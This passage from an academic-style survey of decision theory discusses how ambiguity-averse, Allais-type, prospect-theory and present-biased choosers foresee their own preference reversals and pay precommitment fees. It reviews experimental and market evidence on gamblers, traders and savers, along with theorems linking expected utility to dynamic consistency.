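After a mismatch, there are two possibilities.

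- She prefers the bet on life to the bet on heads. After a match she is indifferent between them. So whatever she learns, she will like the bet on life at least as much as the bet on heads, although she now prefers heads.
- She likes the bet on heads at least as much as the bet on life. After a mismatch these bets are equivalent to no life and tails, so she likes the bet on no life at least as much as the bet on tails. After a match she is indifferent between those two. So whatever she learns, she will like the bet on no life at least as much as the bet on tails, although she now prefers tails.

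Either way, she can foresee that her preference will reverse. In the Ellsberg urn, the clear claim can be that the ball is red and the ambiguous one that it is black. The two claims have the same truth value only if the ball is yellow, which makes both false, so learning whether they match means learning whether the ball is yellow. The cautious chooser is in the second situation, because she prefers betting on red to betting on black once she knows that the ball is not yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already argued from the same two possibilities for this urn. Elga and Gustafsson extend the argument to any pair of claims about which someone has the two betting preferences.

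### The fee

Suppose the second possibility holds. The chooser starts with a bet on tails that carries a $1 deduction whether it wins or loses. At the first node she can pay another $1, after which she keeps the bet and gets no further information or choices. If she declines, she learns whether there is a match and can then exchange her bet for a bet on no life with no deduction.

She would make the exchange after either piece of news. After a match, the two bets pay the same, except that hers pays $1 less. After a mismatch, she likes the bet on no life at least as much as a full bet on tails, and therefore more than a bet on tails that pays $1 less. Without the first deduction, she might be indifferent after the news, and we couldn't predict whether she would make the exchange.

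So if she declines to pay, she ends up with the bet on no life. Before she learns anything, she prefers the bet on tails to the bet on no life, and if the sums are small enough, she still prefers the bet on tails minus $2. She therefore pays. If she had refused every offer, she would have kept the bet on tails minus only $1, which is better in every state. If the first possibility holds instead, the same tree works with heads in place of tails and life in place of no life.

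This tree too is BI-terminating, so she need not trust herself to be rational after a mistake.

A variant works against myopic and naive choosers. They start with a slightly improved bet on no life, trade it for a bet on tails with a small deduction, and then, after the news, trade that for an ordinary bet on no life, which is worse than the bet they started with.

### What the argument leaves out

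Earlier results relied on stronger assumptions than Elga and Gustafsson's. Seidenfeld's 1988 theorem assumed lotteries with given probabilities, stochastic dominance and full backward induction. Epstein and Le Breton's 1993 result assumed most of Savage's axioms, including one requiring that the size of the prize not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. Elga and Gustafsson use none of these. They also do not assume that the chooser follows the Choquet criterion, maxmin expected utility or any other formula, so their argument would also apply to theories that nobody has yet thought of. The chooser may regard every claim as somewhat ambiguous, and may dislike ambiguity in some cases and seek it in others. If she seeks ambiguity, the clear claim and the ambiguous one are swapped in the two betting preferences, and the same proof works.

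With a further dominance principle, they can weaken the first preference, so that she need only like the bet on heads at least as much as the bet on life.

The argument assumes that preferences are complete, so it does not cover someone who cannot compare ambiguous bets with clear ones. Gustafsson has a separate money pump for that case. The argument also does not cover someone who uses ambiguity only to break ties and would not pay even a cent to avoid it. Elga and Gustafsson do not count such a person as ambiguity-averse, since her choices match those of some expected-utility maximiser.

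Ellsberg wrote that ambiguity-averse people do not throw away utility, as they would if they sometimes chose dominated strategies. Elga and Gustafsson reply that such people do throw it away. They acknowledge that a full case against ambiguity-averse preferences would also have to show that suitable preferences without ambiguity aversion escape such money pumps.

### Free information and expected utility

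An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to pay to avoid information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in Savage's theory, looking at free evidence before deciding has at least as high an expected utility as ignoring it, and a higher one if there is some chance that the evidence will change the decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces forerunners of the result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

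The proof is short. Let e stand for a possible result of the observation and a for an act she could choose. Then

Σ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) EU(a | e) = maxₐ EU(a).

On the left, she learns the result first and picks the best act for each one. In the middle, she must pick the same act for every result, which cannot give her a higher expected utility. The last step holds because the expected utility of an act is the average of its expected utilities given each result. It also requires that she update her probabilities in the standard way, that the observation cost nothing, and that it not affect the events she is betting on.

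The last step fails for the chooser with Ellsberg preferences. She values the bet on black or yellow at $66.67, but she would value it at $100 if she learned that the ball is yellow and at nothing if she learned that it is not. These two values average to $66.67 only if yellow has a chance of two-thirds, while her valuation after learning that the ball is not yellow already assumes a separate worst case for black. No single assignment of probabilities accounts for all her valuations of the bets.

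In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988), Wakker proved a converse for choices with known probabilities. Anyone whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous but violate independence will decline free information in some decision problem. Suppose she prefers B to A, but prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. She must choose between the mixtures, and somebody offers to tell her first whether the chance event has ruled out C. If she accepts and C is ruled out, she will take B, so accepting amounts to choosing the mixture with B. If she declines, she can choose the mixture with A, which she prefers, so she declines.

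The Allais lotteries fit this pattern. Suppose a chooser with the risk function p² must pick L1 or L2, and can first learn whether one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up. If it has, she will take the gamble, so accepting the information amounts to choosing L2. Without the information, she can choose L1, which she prefers. She would pay up to $9,900 not to know, the same amount she would pay to have the swap withdrawn, because either payment lets her avoid L2.

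Wakker needs her only to predict the choice she will make after learning, not to approve of it in advance. Advance approval would be dynamic consistency, which is roughly equivalent to independence, so assuming it would have left the argument with no force. He also assumes that the news changes nothing else. If she fears bad news or wants to avoid responsibility, those feelings belong in the description of the outcomes. He admits that this can look circular, since one could answer any violation of independence by saying that something else must have changed. He allows that readers may take the paper as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

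Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, noted that Wakker uses one chance event for both mixtures. Suppose instead that each mixture has its own die, and that C is the best prize. If the chooser learns how both dice have landed, she can pick a mixture that gives her C, and misses it only if neither does, so she may well want to know. Sobel accepted that Wakker needs only one kind of case in which she would refuse the information, and thought that this was enough to challenge the rationality of her preferences.

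In the same set of commentaries, the economist David Kelsey asked whether it is irrational to refuse a test for a gene that causes death at around 40. Someone might refuse because she would rather not live with the knowledge, even if it didn't change what she could do. Wakker answered that she should be indifferent to the test if it would affect neither her later actions nor her utilities, but he suspected that in Kelsey's example the news did change her utilities. The chooser with Allais preferences has a different reason to refuse information. She doesn't mind the news itself and refuses it only because of the bet she would make after hearing it.

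### Defences of declining evidence

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that gathering more evidence before a decision, even when it is free, is sometimes not a rational means to one's ends, because the gains from good evidence do not make up for the risk of misleading evidence. In the Allais case, learning that one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up leads the chooser to give up a sure $1M for a gamble. The news misleads her if the ticket is number 1, because she then loses the million, but she wins $5M on tickets 2 to 11. Before the draw, she gives the possible loss more weight than the possible gain, so by her own standards she is better off without the news.

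This explains her refusal without assuming that she fears the truth, but the news is risky for her only because she can't trust herself to keep the million after hearing it.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) extend the point from action to belief. Most people think that, at least in ideal cases, it is wrong to avoid evidence if one wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that Buchak's view is inconsistent with this, because if the risk-avoidance she defends is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even from the point of view of accuracy. Someone sure that it is always wrong in such cases can therefore take their result as a reason to reject her theory.

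Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend Ellsberg preferences in another way. They suggest that people value chances for their own sake, and that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that a half-chance of a prize is worth more than half as much as the prize. A person with this attitude wants to even out her chances across the ways the world might be, so she prefers a known chance of one-third to a chance that may be anywhere between zero and two-thirds. In some circumstances, she will also be averse to information and care about when uncertainty is resolved. Bradley and Stefánsson accept these consequences and deny that they are signs of irrationality.

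In Jaffray's tree, such a person might keep to the bet on black after heads because it was part of a plan that had given her a known one-third chance. She would then violate separability. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that caring about chances can justify this, and can also justify violating the principle that a plan is worth the same as the one-stage bet with the same payoffs. If she kept to the plan, she would have no reason to settle for D. The defence therefore does not help a sophisticated chooser who cares only about the prizes and ignores the parts of the tree she can no longer reach.

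## Gamblers and savers: whether people foresee their reversals and pay for commitment

A person will pay a precommitment fee only if she foresees her own reversal and cannot prevent it for free. We need experiments and market data to learn how often real people would pay. Most of the evidence concerns gamblers and investors, whose plans change because of their attitudes to risk, and savers, whose plans change because of impatience.

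### A plan to stop after losing

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the money they brought to the casino. A loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size, and each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. They also weight probabilities, much as in risk-weighted expected utility, and overweight small chances of extreme outcomes.

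The economist Nicholas Barberis applied the theory to gambling in *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2012). He predicted that a person who refuses a single fair bet may accept it as part of a series, because she plans to carry on if she wins and stop if she loses. He also predicted that once she is playing, she will instead stop if she wins and carry on if she loses.

An example with two bets shows why. Suppose the gambler can bet $10 on a fair coin and then, if she likes, another $10. Each dollar she wins counts for 1 unit up to $10 and 0.8 after that, and a loss counts 1.2 times as much as a gain of the same size. Winning $20 is therefore worth 18 units, and losing $20 is worth −21.6. She gives a one-in-four chance a weight of 0.30, an even chance 0.42 and a three-in-four chance 0.57, which is close to what Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains.

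| Plan | Possible results | Value before betting |
|---|---|---|
| Don't bet | $0 | 0 |
| Bet once | +$10 (½), −$10 (½) | −0.84 |
| Bet again only after a win | +$20 (¼), $0 (¼), −$10 (½) | 0.36 |
| Bet again only after a loss | +$10 (½), $0 (¼), −$20 (¼) | −2.28 |
| Bet twice regardless | +$20 (¼), $0 (½), −$20 (¼) | −1.08 |

The only plan she prefers to staying out is to bet again after a win and stop after a loss. But if she wins the first toss, keeping the $10 is worth 10 to her and betting again only 7.56 (0.42 × 18), so she stops. If she loses the first toss, stopping is worth −12. Betting again is worth about −9.07 (−0.42 × 21.6), because it gives her an even chance of getting her money back, so she bets again.

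The chooser with the millions reverses her preference for the same reason. Before the first toss, planning to bet again after a win cuts the chance of a gain from one-half to one-quarter, which lowers the weight she gives the gain only from 0.42 to 0.30. After a win, betting again cuts the chance of a gain from certainty to one-half, which lowers the weight from 1 to 0.42.

A naive gambler therefore starts betting and ends up following the plan she valued least. A sophisticated gambler foresees this and stays out. If the casino offered to bind her to the plan she likes, she would pay up to about 44 cents, since a fee of f dollars lowers that plan's value by about 0.82f. Her plan would then be dominated, because she could make the same bets without paying the fee. The casino would have to bind her after both a win and a loss. If it only made her leave after a loss, she would still stop after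 a win, leaving a single bet worth −0.84 to her.

An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would gain nothing from the offer. Her best betting plan at the outset is to stop after a win and bet again after a loss, but she values even that plan at −0.4, so she stays out.

### Never stopping and never starting

A longer series of bets lets the gambler plan for a small chance of a much larger gain. In 2015, Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack studied a naive gambler who can go on betting without a time limit, and proved that she never chooses to stop. However much she has won or lost, she can always plan to leave if she loses a little more and to carry on if she wins. When she reaches the loss at which she meant to leave, she prefers a new plan of the same kind. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows, however, that she may stop if she can leave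 the decision partly to chance.

By contrast, Strack and Ebert's *Never, Ever Getting Started* considers a sophisticated gambler, who knows that her plans will change but cannot commit herself. She takes fewer risks than an expected-utility maximiser with the same utility function. Under most versions of prospect theory, she never gambles or invests in the stock market, however high the expected gains. Many people do invest, so this result could count against prospect theory as much as against the idea that investors are sophisticated. The published version of the paper presents it as an illustration of how hard it is to apply prospect theory to choices over time.

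Sophisticated and naive gamblers differ less when the number of bets is limited. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) works through cases with ten periods, and in one of them the sophisticated gambler does play and leaves when she is ahead. Whatever the parameters, she stops no later than a naive gambler.

In the two-bet example, a sophisticated gambler would pay at most about 44 cents for commitment. But commitment could be worth a great deal to her if, without it, she would refuse an investment with very high expected gains.

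### Sorting people into types

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested whether people choose differently before and after a chance event. Each participant made a single choice for real money. Some chose between a safer and a riskier prize after surviving an opening lottery, while others committed to a choice before it. The two groups chose differently, although both had plans available with the same overall chances of the same prizes. This is the kind of dynamic inconsistency that Etchart-Vincent tests for, but the 1998 experiment could not show whether anyone foresaw it.

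John Hey and Gianna Lotito addressed that question in *Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009) by observing both the choices people made in decision trees and how much they valued the trees. Valuations help because a naive chooser values a tree by the plan she hopes to carry out, while a sophisticated chooser values it by the plan she predicts she will carry out. Most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. In *Dynamic Decision Making: What Do People Do?* (2011), Hey and Luca Panaccione had people divide money between risky uses in two stages. They classified most participants as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and rather few as naive.

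Naive choosers are more common in one experiment than in the other, but sophisticated choosers are a minority in both. A resolute chooser would not pay a precommitment fee either, because she expects to keep to her plan without help.

### Loss limits that traders move

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on gambling plans, combining trading records with experiments. An earlier draft (2021) covers 187,521 customers of an online broker between 2013 and 2015, most of whom were betting on exchange rates with borrowed money. The broker required every trader opening a position to set limits on gains and losses at which it would close the position. Traders could later move the limits or close the position by hand.

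When the researchers classified traders by the plan they used most often, 46% set the loss limit closer to the opening price than the gain limit, 32% did the reverse, and 22% kept the default of equal distances. Like the gambler with two bets, the largest group planned to stop early after losing. But when traders were losing, they most often moved the loss limit further away, and when they were winning, they most often sold before the price reached the gain limit.

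Heimer and his co-authors doubt that learning about the market explains much of why traders changed their plans, since half of the positions lasted less than about four hours. They also recruited 940 people online for experiments in which there was nothing to learn. Some could make only one fair bet of 10 cents. The others received $2.60 and could bet 10 cents at a time, for up to 26 rounds, until they chose to stop.

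Some of those with many rounds decided as they went along. Others first set a gain limit and a loss limit, which were binding for one group and only a reminder for another. More than 80% of the plans had a tighter limit for losses than for gains, and the gain limit was on average 3.81 times the loss limit. Yet participants who bet without setting limits were three times as likely to quit after winning the first round as after losing it.

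In Heimer and colleagues' analysis, prospect theory fits this pattern, but expected utility theory and a rank-dependent theory without a reference point do not. The findings are therefore not direct evidence about a chooser with Buchak's risk function, even though such a chooser also weights probabilities. In a later draft with 2,621 participants, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) tested the mechanism by removing the sequence. They offered people a choice between a sure payment and two single gambles, one resembling the results people had planned for and the other resembling the results of their actual behaviour. Participants overwhelmingly chose the gamble that resembled the plans.

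### Limits that do not bind

People were more willing to start betting when they had binding limits than when they had none. Heimer and his co-authors take this as evidence that a significant proportion of them foresaw their own inconsistency. But the limits were free, and the experimenters decided who got them. The result shows that free commitment makes a gamble more attractive, but not how much anyone would pay for the commitment.

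The limits that served only as reminders attracted about as many people as the binding ones. A fully sophisticated gambler would have seen that the reminders were nearly worthless, because 80.7% of the 57 participants who reached such a limit kept betting. Perhaps the people attracted by the reminders knew they needed restraint but overestimated how much a reminder would help. Setting limits may instead have reassured people who had not foreseen any problem, in which case some of the extra entry under binding limits might not have come from foresight either.

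Heimer and colleagues checked several other explanations. Participants did not find the task easier when they had limits. When they were told that no strategy could change the expected payoff of zero, 95.68% started betting, compared with 95.39% without that information. It also made no difference whether they set the limits before or after deciding to bet.

In the researchers' simulations, a representative naive gambler who starts the plan and then abandons it loses as much utility as if she had paid more than 11 cents for certain, although each bet is only 10 cents. Non-binding limits can add to such losses by drawing in people who would otherwise have stayed out. A broker who advertised these limits as protection could profit from people's mistaken belief that the limits would hold them, whereas the precommitment-fee pump works on people who understand exactly what they are buying.

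### A saver who pays for a lay-by

Present bias, the extra weight on the immediate future that Strotz described, produces reversals even when outcomes are certain. In the simplest model, a person counts this month's utility in full and each later month's at half. The online textbook chapter *Commitment* uses this model to explain why someone might pay for a lay-by. The shop takes a deposit and a fee, then keeps the item until the customer has paid for it.

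The saver in the example wants a jacket that she can buy in the third month if she saves until then.

| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Value in month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save for the jacket | 0 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Pay for the lay-by | −1 | 0 | 45 | 21.5 |
| Spend from the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Save, then spend in month 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

In month 1 she likes saving best. But in month 2 she would spend, because the 20 units she could enjoy at once now count in full. That makes spending worth 20 + 5 = 25, while the jacket is still worth only 22.5.

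A naive saver overlooks this. She sees no reason to pay for a lay-by, saves for a month, and then spends the money. In month 1 she would have valued this outcome at 15, less than any other plan in the table.

A sophisticated saver rules out plain saving because she predicts that she would not keep it up. She compares the three remaining plans and pays for the lay-by. Plain saving would have given her one unit more in month 1 and the same in the other months, so it dominates the plan she carries out. She would pay any fee below 2.5 units, because at 2.5 the lay-by would be worth no more to her than spending from the start.

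She pays for the same reason as the chooser with Allais preferences. But her preferences, like those of Ulysses, change as time passes, so her loss is not evidence about attitudes to risk.

Foresight can also hurt an impatient person who has no way to commit. In another example from the same chapter, someone can see one of three films: an adequate one today (worth 6), a good one next week (worth 10), or a great one the week after (worth 16). She gives future films half weight, so today the good film is worth 5 to her and the great one 8. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the great film, but next week she prefers the good film at 10 to the great one at 8, and sees the good one instead. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this switch and sees the adequate film today, because 6 is more than 5. She would give up as much as 2 units today for a non-refundable ticket to the great film.

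*Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021), a survey of such problems, cites a result by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin that generalises the example. When the reward is immediate, a sophisticated person with present bias tends to act too early, and can end up with lower long-run utility than a naive one. The adequate film is not a dominated choice by her preferences today, though, since she prefers it to waiting for the good film next week.

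### Commitment that costs nothing

The shop can charge the saver only if she has no cheaper way to bind herself. Suppose she promises a friend 6 units in month 3 if she spends the money in month 2 (any penalty above 5 units would work). Spending would then be worth 20 + ½(10 − 6) = 22, which is less than 22.5, so she would keep saving and never have to pay her friend. She would get the full 22.5 instead of the 21.5 the lay-by would leave her.

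The website stickK offers this kind of arrangement. A user sets a goal and a deadline, and names a sum that goes to a charity, or to an organisation she dislikes, if she fails. In *Commitment*, a smoker values a month of smoking at 5 and the better health from abstaining at 8. When the month comes, she values the health at only 4, so she would smoke. If she has staked 5 units, the possible loss is also halved, and smoking is worth only 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so she abstains and keeps her stake. She expects never to pay the penalty, so its size does not affect her expected loss.

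Real people can fail even with money at stake. The chapter describes a doctoral student who regularly promised to pay sums such as $500 to the National Rifle Association if a piece of work wasn't finished, and who met every target but one. Someone who allows for such failures will see a stake as a possible expense, and may prefer to pay a small fee to remove the temptation altogether.

Uncertainty also reduces what she would pay for a lay-by. Suppose the saver thinks she may have an emergency in month 2 that would triple the value of any money she spends then. If the probability of an emergency is q, spending from the start is worth 20 + 10q. The lay-by is still worth 21.5, because she cannot get her deposit back. She would refuse it if the chance of an emergency were above 15%, even though she is certain that she would otherwise fail to save.

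*Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti 2013) analyses what a firm should sell to people who want both commitment and flexibility. A savings account could reward deposits and penalise withdrawals so that an inconsistent customer saves the right amount in every circumstance. She would pay more for this than for an ordinary account. But customers with good self-control would want the account too, since they would collect more rewards and pay fewer penalties. If the firm cannot tell its customers apart, it does best to make the account less flexible than the inconsistent customer would like. The people who most need commitment then get a worse product and will pay less for it.

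### What people pay

If many people wanted commitment badly, sellers should be able to charge for it. David Laibson and colleagues calculated that for people who discount the future as their model assumes, a perfect way to commit savings would be worth 36% of consumption at age twenty. *Commitment and Self-Control* (Noor 2005) collects observations by other economists that make such a high value doubtful. Christmas clubs and individual retirement accounts restrict access to savings, yet their returns are comparable to those of other investments. If savers valued the restrictions, they would accept lower returns.

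American retirement accounts suggest the same. When a 1986 tax reform removed the tax benefits for people with higher incomes, contributions fell by 62%, although the penalties for early withdrawal stayed the same. The tax benefits seem to have attracted savers more than the commitment did. Noor adds that firms could easily write contracts that commit workers to save, but rarely do.

More people accept commitment when it is free. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that paid no extra interest and locked their money away until a date or savings goal they had chosen. About 28% opened one. This shows that some people will give up access to their money for the sake of commitment, without compensation, but it does not show what fee they would have paid.

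Demand for commitment may be weak even among people who foresee their reversals. Noor suggests that committing oneself can itself take self-control. A smoker deciding today whether to make cigarettes unavailable tomorrow may already feel tempted by the thought of smoking tomorrow. He knows he would be better off without the option, but giving it up is too hard, so he would not pay a fee to precommit. This might explain why alcoholics who say they want disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, often fail to take it.

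An exploiter would therefore probably find few customers for the precommitment-fee pump. Most people in Hey's experiments did not choose in the sophisticated way, and those who do may have a free substitute for paid commitment or want to keep their options open. But the right customer might still pay a large sum to be bound to a plan, for example a sophisticated investor who would otherwise never buy shares.

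### Paying for something else

Some people who seem to be paying for commitment may just have misjudged their future behavior. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied gym members who had chosen a monthly contract costing more than $70. They went so rarely that they paid over $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the members probably overestimated how often they would go. A sophisticated person might also choose the monthly contract, because it makes each further visit free and so encourages her to go, but they consider this explanation less likely. If the members did overestimate, a better forecast would have saved them money by leading them to buy the pass.

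Mariana Carrera and colleagues, in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), found a more direct sign of confusion in an experiment with 1,248 gym members. They offered some contracts that penalised people for going too rarely and others for going too often. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Present bias could explain one of these choices but hardly both. When the researchers made people more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, although this awareness should have made them want commitment more.

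These findings weaken the common inference that people who pay for commitment foresee their reversals. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, point out that when a person abandons a plan, an observer who sees only her choices cannot know that she ever had it. Economists therefore look for what O'Donoghue and Rabin called "smoking guns", such as a person giving something up to restrict her own later choices. But a payment is good evidence of foresight only if the buyer understood the contract and would have changed her mind without it.

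Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, proposes comparing people's decisions about commitment with what they later choose when no commitment binds them. A sophisticated person picks the right commitments, while a naive one passes up some that would have helped her. An experimenter could apply this idea to the precommitment-fee pump by charging people a fee to remove an option, having told them that a few randomly chosen buyers would get the fee back and keep the option. Refunded buyers who then took the option would have been right to expect a reversal, while those who declined it would have paid to prevent a choice they were not going to make.

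## What turns a preference reversal into a loss

The gambler, the saver and the choosers with Allais or Ellsberg preferences have different reasons for changing their minds, but they lose money in much the same way. The table compares the earlier decision problems as a sophisticated chooser faces them, with the same numbers.

| Case | Which preference reverses | What she does | Dominance | Limit on the loss | Can it be repeated? |
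|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences, upfront pump | None; her preferences run in a circle throughout | Pays to keep contract A | Statewise | Over $1M with enough offers | Yes, at once, if she does not expect it |
| Allais, later swap | The sure million over the gamble | Pays to have the swap withdrawn | Statewise | $9,900 | With a new draw |
| Allais, coin toss alone | Refusing both trades over accepting both | Accepts whichever trade comes up | Stochastic only | $7,900 | With a new toss |
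| Allais, coin toss with an opening offer | The same | Pays before the toss | Statewise | Just under $7,900 | With a new toss |
| Ellsberg, coin and urn | A bet on the colour the coin picks over a bet on red | Pays to have the bet on red withdrawn | Statewise | $2, or nearly $33.33 with a larger guaranteed sum | With a new toss and draw |
| Ellsberg, news about yellow | Black or yellow over red or yellow | Pays not to learn | Statewise | $33.33 | With a new draw |
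| Casino gambler | Betting again only after a win | Pays to be bound to her plan | Statewise | About 44 cents | With new bets |
| Saver | Saving over spending | Pays for a lay-by | Statewise | 2.5 units | With something new to save for |

The coin toss is the only case without statewise dominance, because the chooser pays the fee for a trade that leaves her better off in some states. In the other cases she pays only to keep what she had, so the fee makes her worse off in every state.

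### The common pattern

Suppose a sophisticated chooser now likes prospect X best but knows that she will later choose Y unless something prevents her. Somebody offers her X−, a worse version of X that leaves her no later choice. She now prefers X− to Y, so she accepts, although she could have had X by not choosing Y later.

Elga and Gustafsson prove that this pattern does not depend on ambiguity. Suppose a chooser prefers X to Y, but knows that she will like Y at least as much as X whether she learns that some proposition is true or that it is false. Their pump then works on her, assuming that she always prefers a prospect to a soured version of it, and that when she prefers one prospect to another, she still does after a small enough souring of the preferred one. They trace the idea that reversals lead to money pumps at least as far back as a 1971 paper by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein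 and Paul Slovic.

The Allais chooser meets their condition even though only one of the two possible pieces of news changes her mind. If she learns that one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up, she prefers L2 to L1. If she learns that none of them has, she is indifferent, because both lotteries then pay $1M.

The cyclic chooser fits the pattern less well. She prefers A to B at every node of the upfront pump, so her preference between X and Y never reverses. She would take B at the second node only because she predicts that she would otherwise swap A for C at the third.

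### The largest fee

Write X − f for X with a fee of f dollars taken off in every state, and V for the value she gives a prospect at the outset. She pays as long as V(X − f) is greater than V(Y), so the limit f* is the fee at which the two are equal. If every dollar of the fee lowers the value of X by the same amount k, then

f* = [V(X) − V(Y)] / k.

For the Allais chooser who starts with L1, the gap is 0.0099 and a dollar is worth one-millionth of a unit, so the limit is $9,900.

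Y has to be the best plan she would carry out without being bound. For the saver, that means spending from the start. A naive saver ends up doing something worth less, but a sophisticated saver would never do it, so it doesn't affect the fee.

The amount she pays does not depend on how strongly she will prefer Y later. After the draw, the Allais chooser will value the gamble at 1.65 and the million at 1. If she were going to value the gamble at only 1.01, but still valued L1 and L2 as she does now, she would pay the same $9,900.

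An exploiter cannot exceed the limit by charging in instalments if the chooser knows about them all in advance. Suppose keeping X takes several payments and refusing the first leads to Y. She adds up the payments before making the first, and refuses if the total is above f*. An exploiter can take more only by adding a fee she did not expect.

Cyclic preferences have no such limit, because no V can represent them. V would have to give A a higher value than B, B a higher value than C, and C a higher value than A. Each offer in the million-dollar series relies on a difference of one cent, but the differences add up as the offers repeat the cycle.

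### Reversals without a dominated plan

A chooser can foresee a reversal, give up the plan she likes best and still avoid a dominated plan. Lotito reviews a decision tree by the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in which this happens. At the first node, the chooser can take a prospect A or toss a fair coin. On one side of the coin she gets B, and on the other she chooses between C and D. She prefers D to C, but before the toss she prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of B or D. She ranks A between these two mixtures.

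For example, let A be a sure $380,000, B nothing, C an even chance of $3M and D a sure $1M. Suppose that r(p) = (p + p²)/2, u($1M) = 1 and u($3M) = 2.5, with utility linear up to $1M.

| Plan | Prospect at the outset | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Toss, then gamble | ¼ chance of $3M | 0.391 |
| Take A | $380,000 for certain | 0.380 |
| Toss, then take the million | ½ chance of $1M | 0.375 |

If the coin gives her the choice, she will value the million at 1 and the gamble at 0.9375, so she will take the million. She foresees this and takes the $380,000. She likes the plan to gamble better, but it does not dominate the $380,000, because it has a three-in-four chance of paying nothing.

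Now replace A with a quarter chance of $3M less a fee, settled by the same coin and the same gamble. If each dollar of the fee lowers her utility by one-millionth of a unit whatever she wins, she will pay up to $15,625. Her preferences have not changed, but her plan is now dominated because the option that binds her is the plan she likes best minus a fee, whereas the $380,000 was a different prospect.

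The souring can be a missed gain instead of a payment. In Jaffray's tree, the bet D pays a dollar less than the best plan, and nobody collects that dollar. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) gives another example, in which a chooser with cyclic preferences misses a bonus that nobody else collects.

Ties can also prevent a loss. If she is indifferent between X and Y now, f* is zero. If she will be indifferent later, she may keep X anyway, so she cannot firmly predict a switch that would give her a reason to pay. An exploiter can sometimes break a later tie by making X slightly worse from the start, as Elga and Gustafsson do with their one-dollar deduction. This fails if she now prefers X only as a tie-breaker, because even the smallest deduction would cancel that preference too.

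### Why an expected-utility maximiser does not reverse

Let the events A₁, A₂ and so on be the pieces of news she might receive, exactly one of which will be true. Each state eᵢ belongs to one of these events and gives her outcome cᵢ. Jaffray writes the expected utility of a plan as

Σᵢ P(eᵢ)u(cᵢ) = Σⱼ P(Aⱼ) [ Σ P(eᵢ | Aⱼ)u(cᵢ) ],

where the sum in brackets covers the states in Aⱼ. If she updates by Bayes' rule, the bracket is exactly the expected utility she will calculate once she learns Aⱼ. Suppose Y will be at least as good as X after every possible piece of news. Then every bracket is at least as large for Y as for X, and so is the whole sum. She therefore cannot prefer X now.

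The Allais lotteries illustrate this. With r(p) = p and the earlier utilities, she values L2 at 1.09 and L1 at 1, a difference of 0.09. After the draw has narrowed to eleven tickets, she values the gamble at 20/11 and the million at 1, a difference of 9/11. Multiplying 9/11 by the 11% chance of reaching this point gives the original 0.09. With r(p) = p², the difference is −0.0099 before the draw and about 0.65 after it. Multiplying the later difference by a probability cannot give the earlier one, because they have opposite signs.

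Bayes' rule is essential here. Suppose someone maximises expected utility but overreacts to news. When she learns that one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up, she gives ticket 1 a 60% chance instead of 1/11. She then values the gamble at only 0.8 and would exchange it for $1M. If she holds L2 and foresees such an offer, she will pay up to $90,000 to have it withdrawn, on the same assumptions about fees. Her preferences over lotteries satisfy independence, and she loses only because of how she updates.

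The equation rules out the reversal, but critics have suggested that infinite series of trades can exploit even expected-utility maximisers. Gustafsson argues that they avoid exploitation in those cases too, as long as they use foresight.

### Theorems about consistency

Several theorems connect violations of expected utility theory with trouble in sequential choice, but not all of them are about losing money. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, requires that the results a person may end up with in a decision tree depend only on which results the tree makes possible, not on how the tree is arranged. The same must hold for every later part of the tree, taken as a tree of its own. Hammond proves that anyone who behaves this way has preferences that form an ordering and satisfy independence, along with a version of the sure-thing principle. If her behaviour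 is also continuous, she maximises expected utility.

A sophisticated chooser with Allais preferences violates the requirement even when nobody charges her a fee. In a one-off choice between L1 and L2, she takes L1. If she starts with L1 and can swap after the draw has ruled out some outcomes, she ends up with L2, even though the same two lotteries are available. In McClennen's terms, as Lotito explains them, she respects separability but does not treat a plan in a decision tree as equivalent to the same plan chosen all at once.

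Hammond's theorem applies to both naive and sophisticated choosers, because it concerns what people do rather than what they planned. Hammond (2025) explains in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* that dynamic consistency then holds by construction. Each node counts as the start of a new tree, so there is no earlier plan for the chooser's behaviour to contradict.

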